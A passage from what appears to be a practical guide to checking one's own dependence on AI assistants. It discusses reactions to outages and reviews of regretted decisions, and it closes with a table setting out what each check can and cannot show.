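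This is the most direct check of whether a user gets distressed without AI and is willing to start tasks alone. A scored test can easily miss both because people make a special effort for it. The evidence behind this check is thin and comes mostly from interviews in which regular users described feeling anxious or stuck when ChatGPT was offline.

Annoyance at losing the assistant is weak evidence of dependence, since people are also annoyed when the lift breaks, and a single delay may be sensible. Putting off a two-line reply that the user could easily have written, on most of the planned days without AI, is stronger evidence. A user who switches to another company's assistant within a minute hasn't gone without AI, and has learned only that they don't depend on one particular product.

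### Looking back for regretted decisions

Every few months, the user lists recent decisions, some made with input from an AI and some without. They mark the ones they regret and write down why. They then look for regrets they explained with "it wasn't what I wanted" rather than "it turned out badly".

Everyone regrets some choices, so the user compares regrets about decisions made with AI to regrets about decisions made without it. This comparison is rough. If people take their hardest decisions to an AI, they will probably regret more of those whatever it says. The difference could also easily be chance if they regret three out of ten decisions made with AI and one out of ten made without it.

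An absence of regret is even harder to interpret, since the user's values may have shifted along with the AI's advice. If the user writes a ranked list of what matters to them before asking the AI, they can compare the decision with that list. The list can't show whether a later change in the ranking was a mistake or a change of mind.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
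| Writing down an answer first | How far the user moves towards the AI's advice, and whether this changes over time | Whether moving was a mistake, unless the right answer comes out later |
| Doing a sample of tasks without AI | A large fall in ability, and whether the user over- or underrates themselves | A small or moderate fall, or how hard they try when it isn't a test |
| Explaining the decision without the transcript | Whether the user understands the reasons and can apply them to a new question | Whether they reached the decision themselves, since some good judgements are hard to explain |
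| Asking for the opposite case | Whether, over many decisions, the user's view follows the last argument they read | Whether a single change of mind was a good one |
| Reviewing past chats by type of request | Whether the user asks for more verdicts than before | What they did with the replies, or what they decided without AI |
| Noting one's reaction to an outage | Distress, and reluctance to start alone | Lost ability, unless the user also scores the work |
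| Looking back for regretted decisions | Decisions that the user no longer recognises as their own | Harm that the user doesn't regret, including a shift in values |
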